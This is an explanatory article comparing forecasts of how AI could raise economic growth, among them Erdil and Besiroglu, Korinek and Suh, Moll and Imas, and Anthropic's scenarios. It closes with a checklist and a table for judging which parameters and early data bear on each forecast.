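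Some tasks may stay with people because customers prefer to be served by a person. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of baristas, who earned about 17 dollars an hour in Washington, DC, although machines can already pour coffee. As other goods get cheaper, people can spend more of their income on such services, which then make up a larger share of the economy and hold back its growth.

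Erdil and Besiroglu reply that critics who raise such objections often fail to take seriously an AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. The reply is sound for such an AI. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published forecasts, includes a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold to 18 percent a year, and wages collapse. The dispute is therefore largely about how soon AI will automate the last tasks, if it ever does. Growth models fitted to the past can't be used to predict this, because earlier machines never came close to doing everything.

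### How soon growth could rise

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are optimistic about AI, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider it extremely unlikely that growth in advanced economies will exceed 10 percent within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which they describe as already massive. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way, but expect it to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They cite a prediction of 10 to 15 percent by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and note that even Anthropic's own model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario.

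Korinek agrees that adoption is important. He told Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI capable of amazing things will have no economic impact if nobody uses it. His paper notes that earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly than its scenarios assume, although language models have recently spread faster.

Erdil and Besiroglu partly answer concerns about delay. In their model, growth is only slightly lower if AI investment takes a few years to produce AI workers. But this calculation leaves out the time firms need to reorganise their data, staff and procedures before those workers are useful.

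Current data fit the slower forecasts better, though they do not rule out the faster ones. Zhao Ying (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese-language report on a discussion at Harvard in September 2026, notes that TFP had not clearly surged and that US unemployment was steady at 4.1 percent. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, attributed this to the cost of reorganising firms. He estimated from the time users save with current models that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Adding this to GDP growth of 2 percent gives 3.8 percent, slightly below the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest.

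Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they do not contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth this century. But a slow start would matter for that forecast. Suppose growth reaches 4.5 percent in 2040 and after that only the feedback between ideas and output speeds it up. With an elasticity of 0.32 and the most favourable β of 1, growth would take almost 80 years to reach 30 percent. Explosive growth before 2100 would still require a sudden jump from AI workers cheap enough to build in enormous numbers.

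### A checklist for reading a forecast

1. **Which parameter drives the result?** Change each input by a plausible amount and see how far the forecast moves. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the supply of capital matters far more than the idea equation does.

2. **Which period supports that parameter?** A forecaster who cites all of economic history but takes the elasticity of 0.32 from US data since the 1930s has the support of that period only.

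3. **Does a rival model give the same answer?** Replace the idea equation with a constant rate of technological progress and repeat the calculation. If the result survives, as the jump from cheap AI workers does, doubts about semi-endogenous theory hardly matter. If it disappears, as the later acceleration does, those doubts apply in full.

4. **Which early data would count against it?** The answer should include a quantity, a date and a threshold. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to reveal which scenario is unfolding, unless other economic shocks hide the signs. Productivity is a poor early signal. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only about 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, roughly as much as TFP growth ordinarily fluctuates. The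 use of AI is more informative. The scenarios' equations imply that AI does about 1.4 percent of labour tasks in mid-2026, and that by the start of 2028 the share reaches 2 percent in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one.

The table applies these questions to four of the forecasts.

| Forecast | What drives it | Evidence from the past | Same answer without the idea equation? | Early data against it |
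|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu: a jump in growth from building AI workers | Cost of an AI worker; share of output invested | Saving rates and output in modern economies | Yes | AI workers who can do most jobs remain as expensive as people |
| Davidson: acceleration through more ideas | Research elasticity and β | US research since the 1930s; disputed evidence of acceleration before 1800 | No | AI multiplies research effort in many fields, but technology improves no faster |
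| Korinek and colleagues: 15 percent growth in 2030 | Tasks automated, gain per task and supply of capital | Little beyond AI use up to mid-2026 | Yes, almost exactly | AI does only 2 to 4 percent of labour tasks at the start of 2028 |
| Moll and Imas: 4 to 5 percent over 10 to 15 years | Delay between better AI and higher output | Slow spread of earlier technologies | Yes, if adoption sets the pace | Growth stays well above 5 percent for several years before the mid-2030s |
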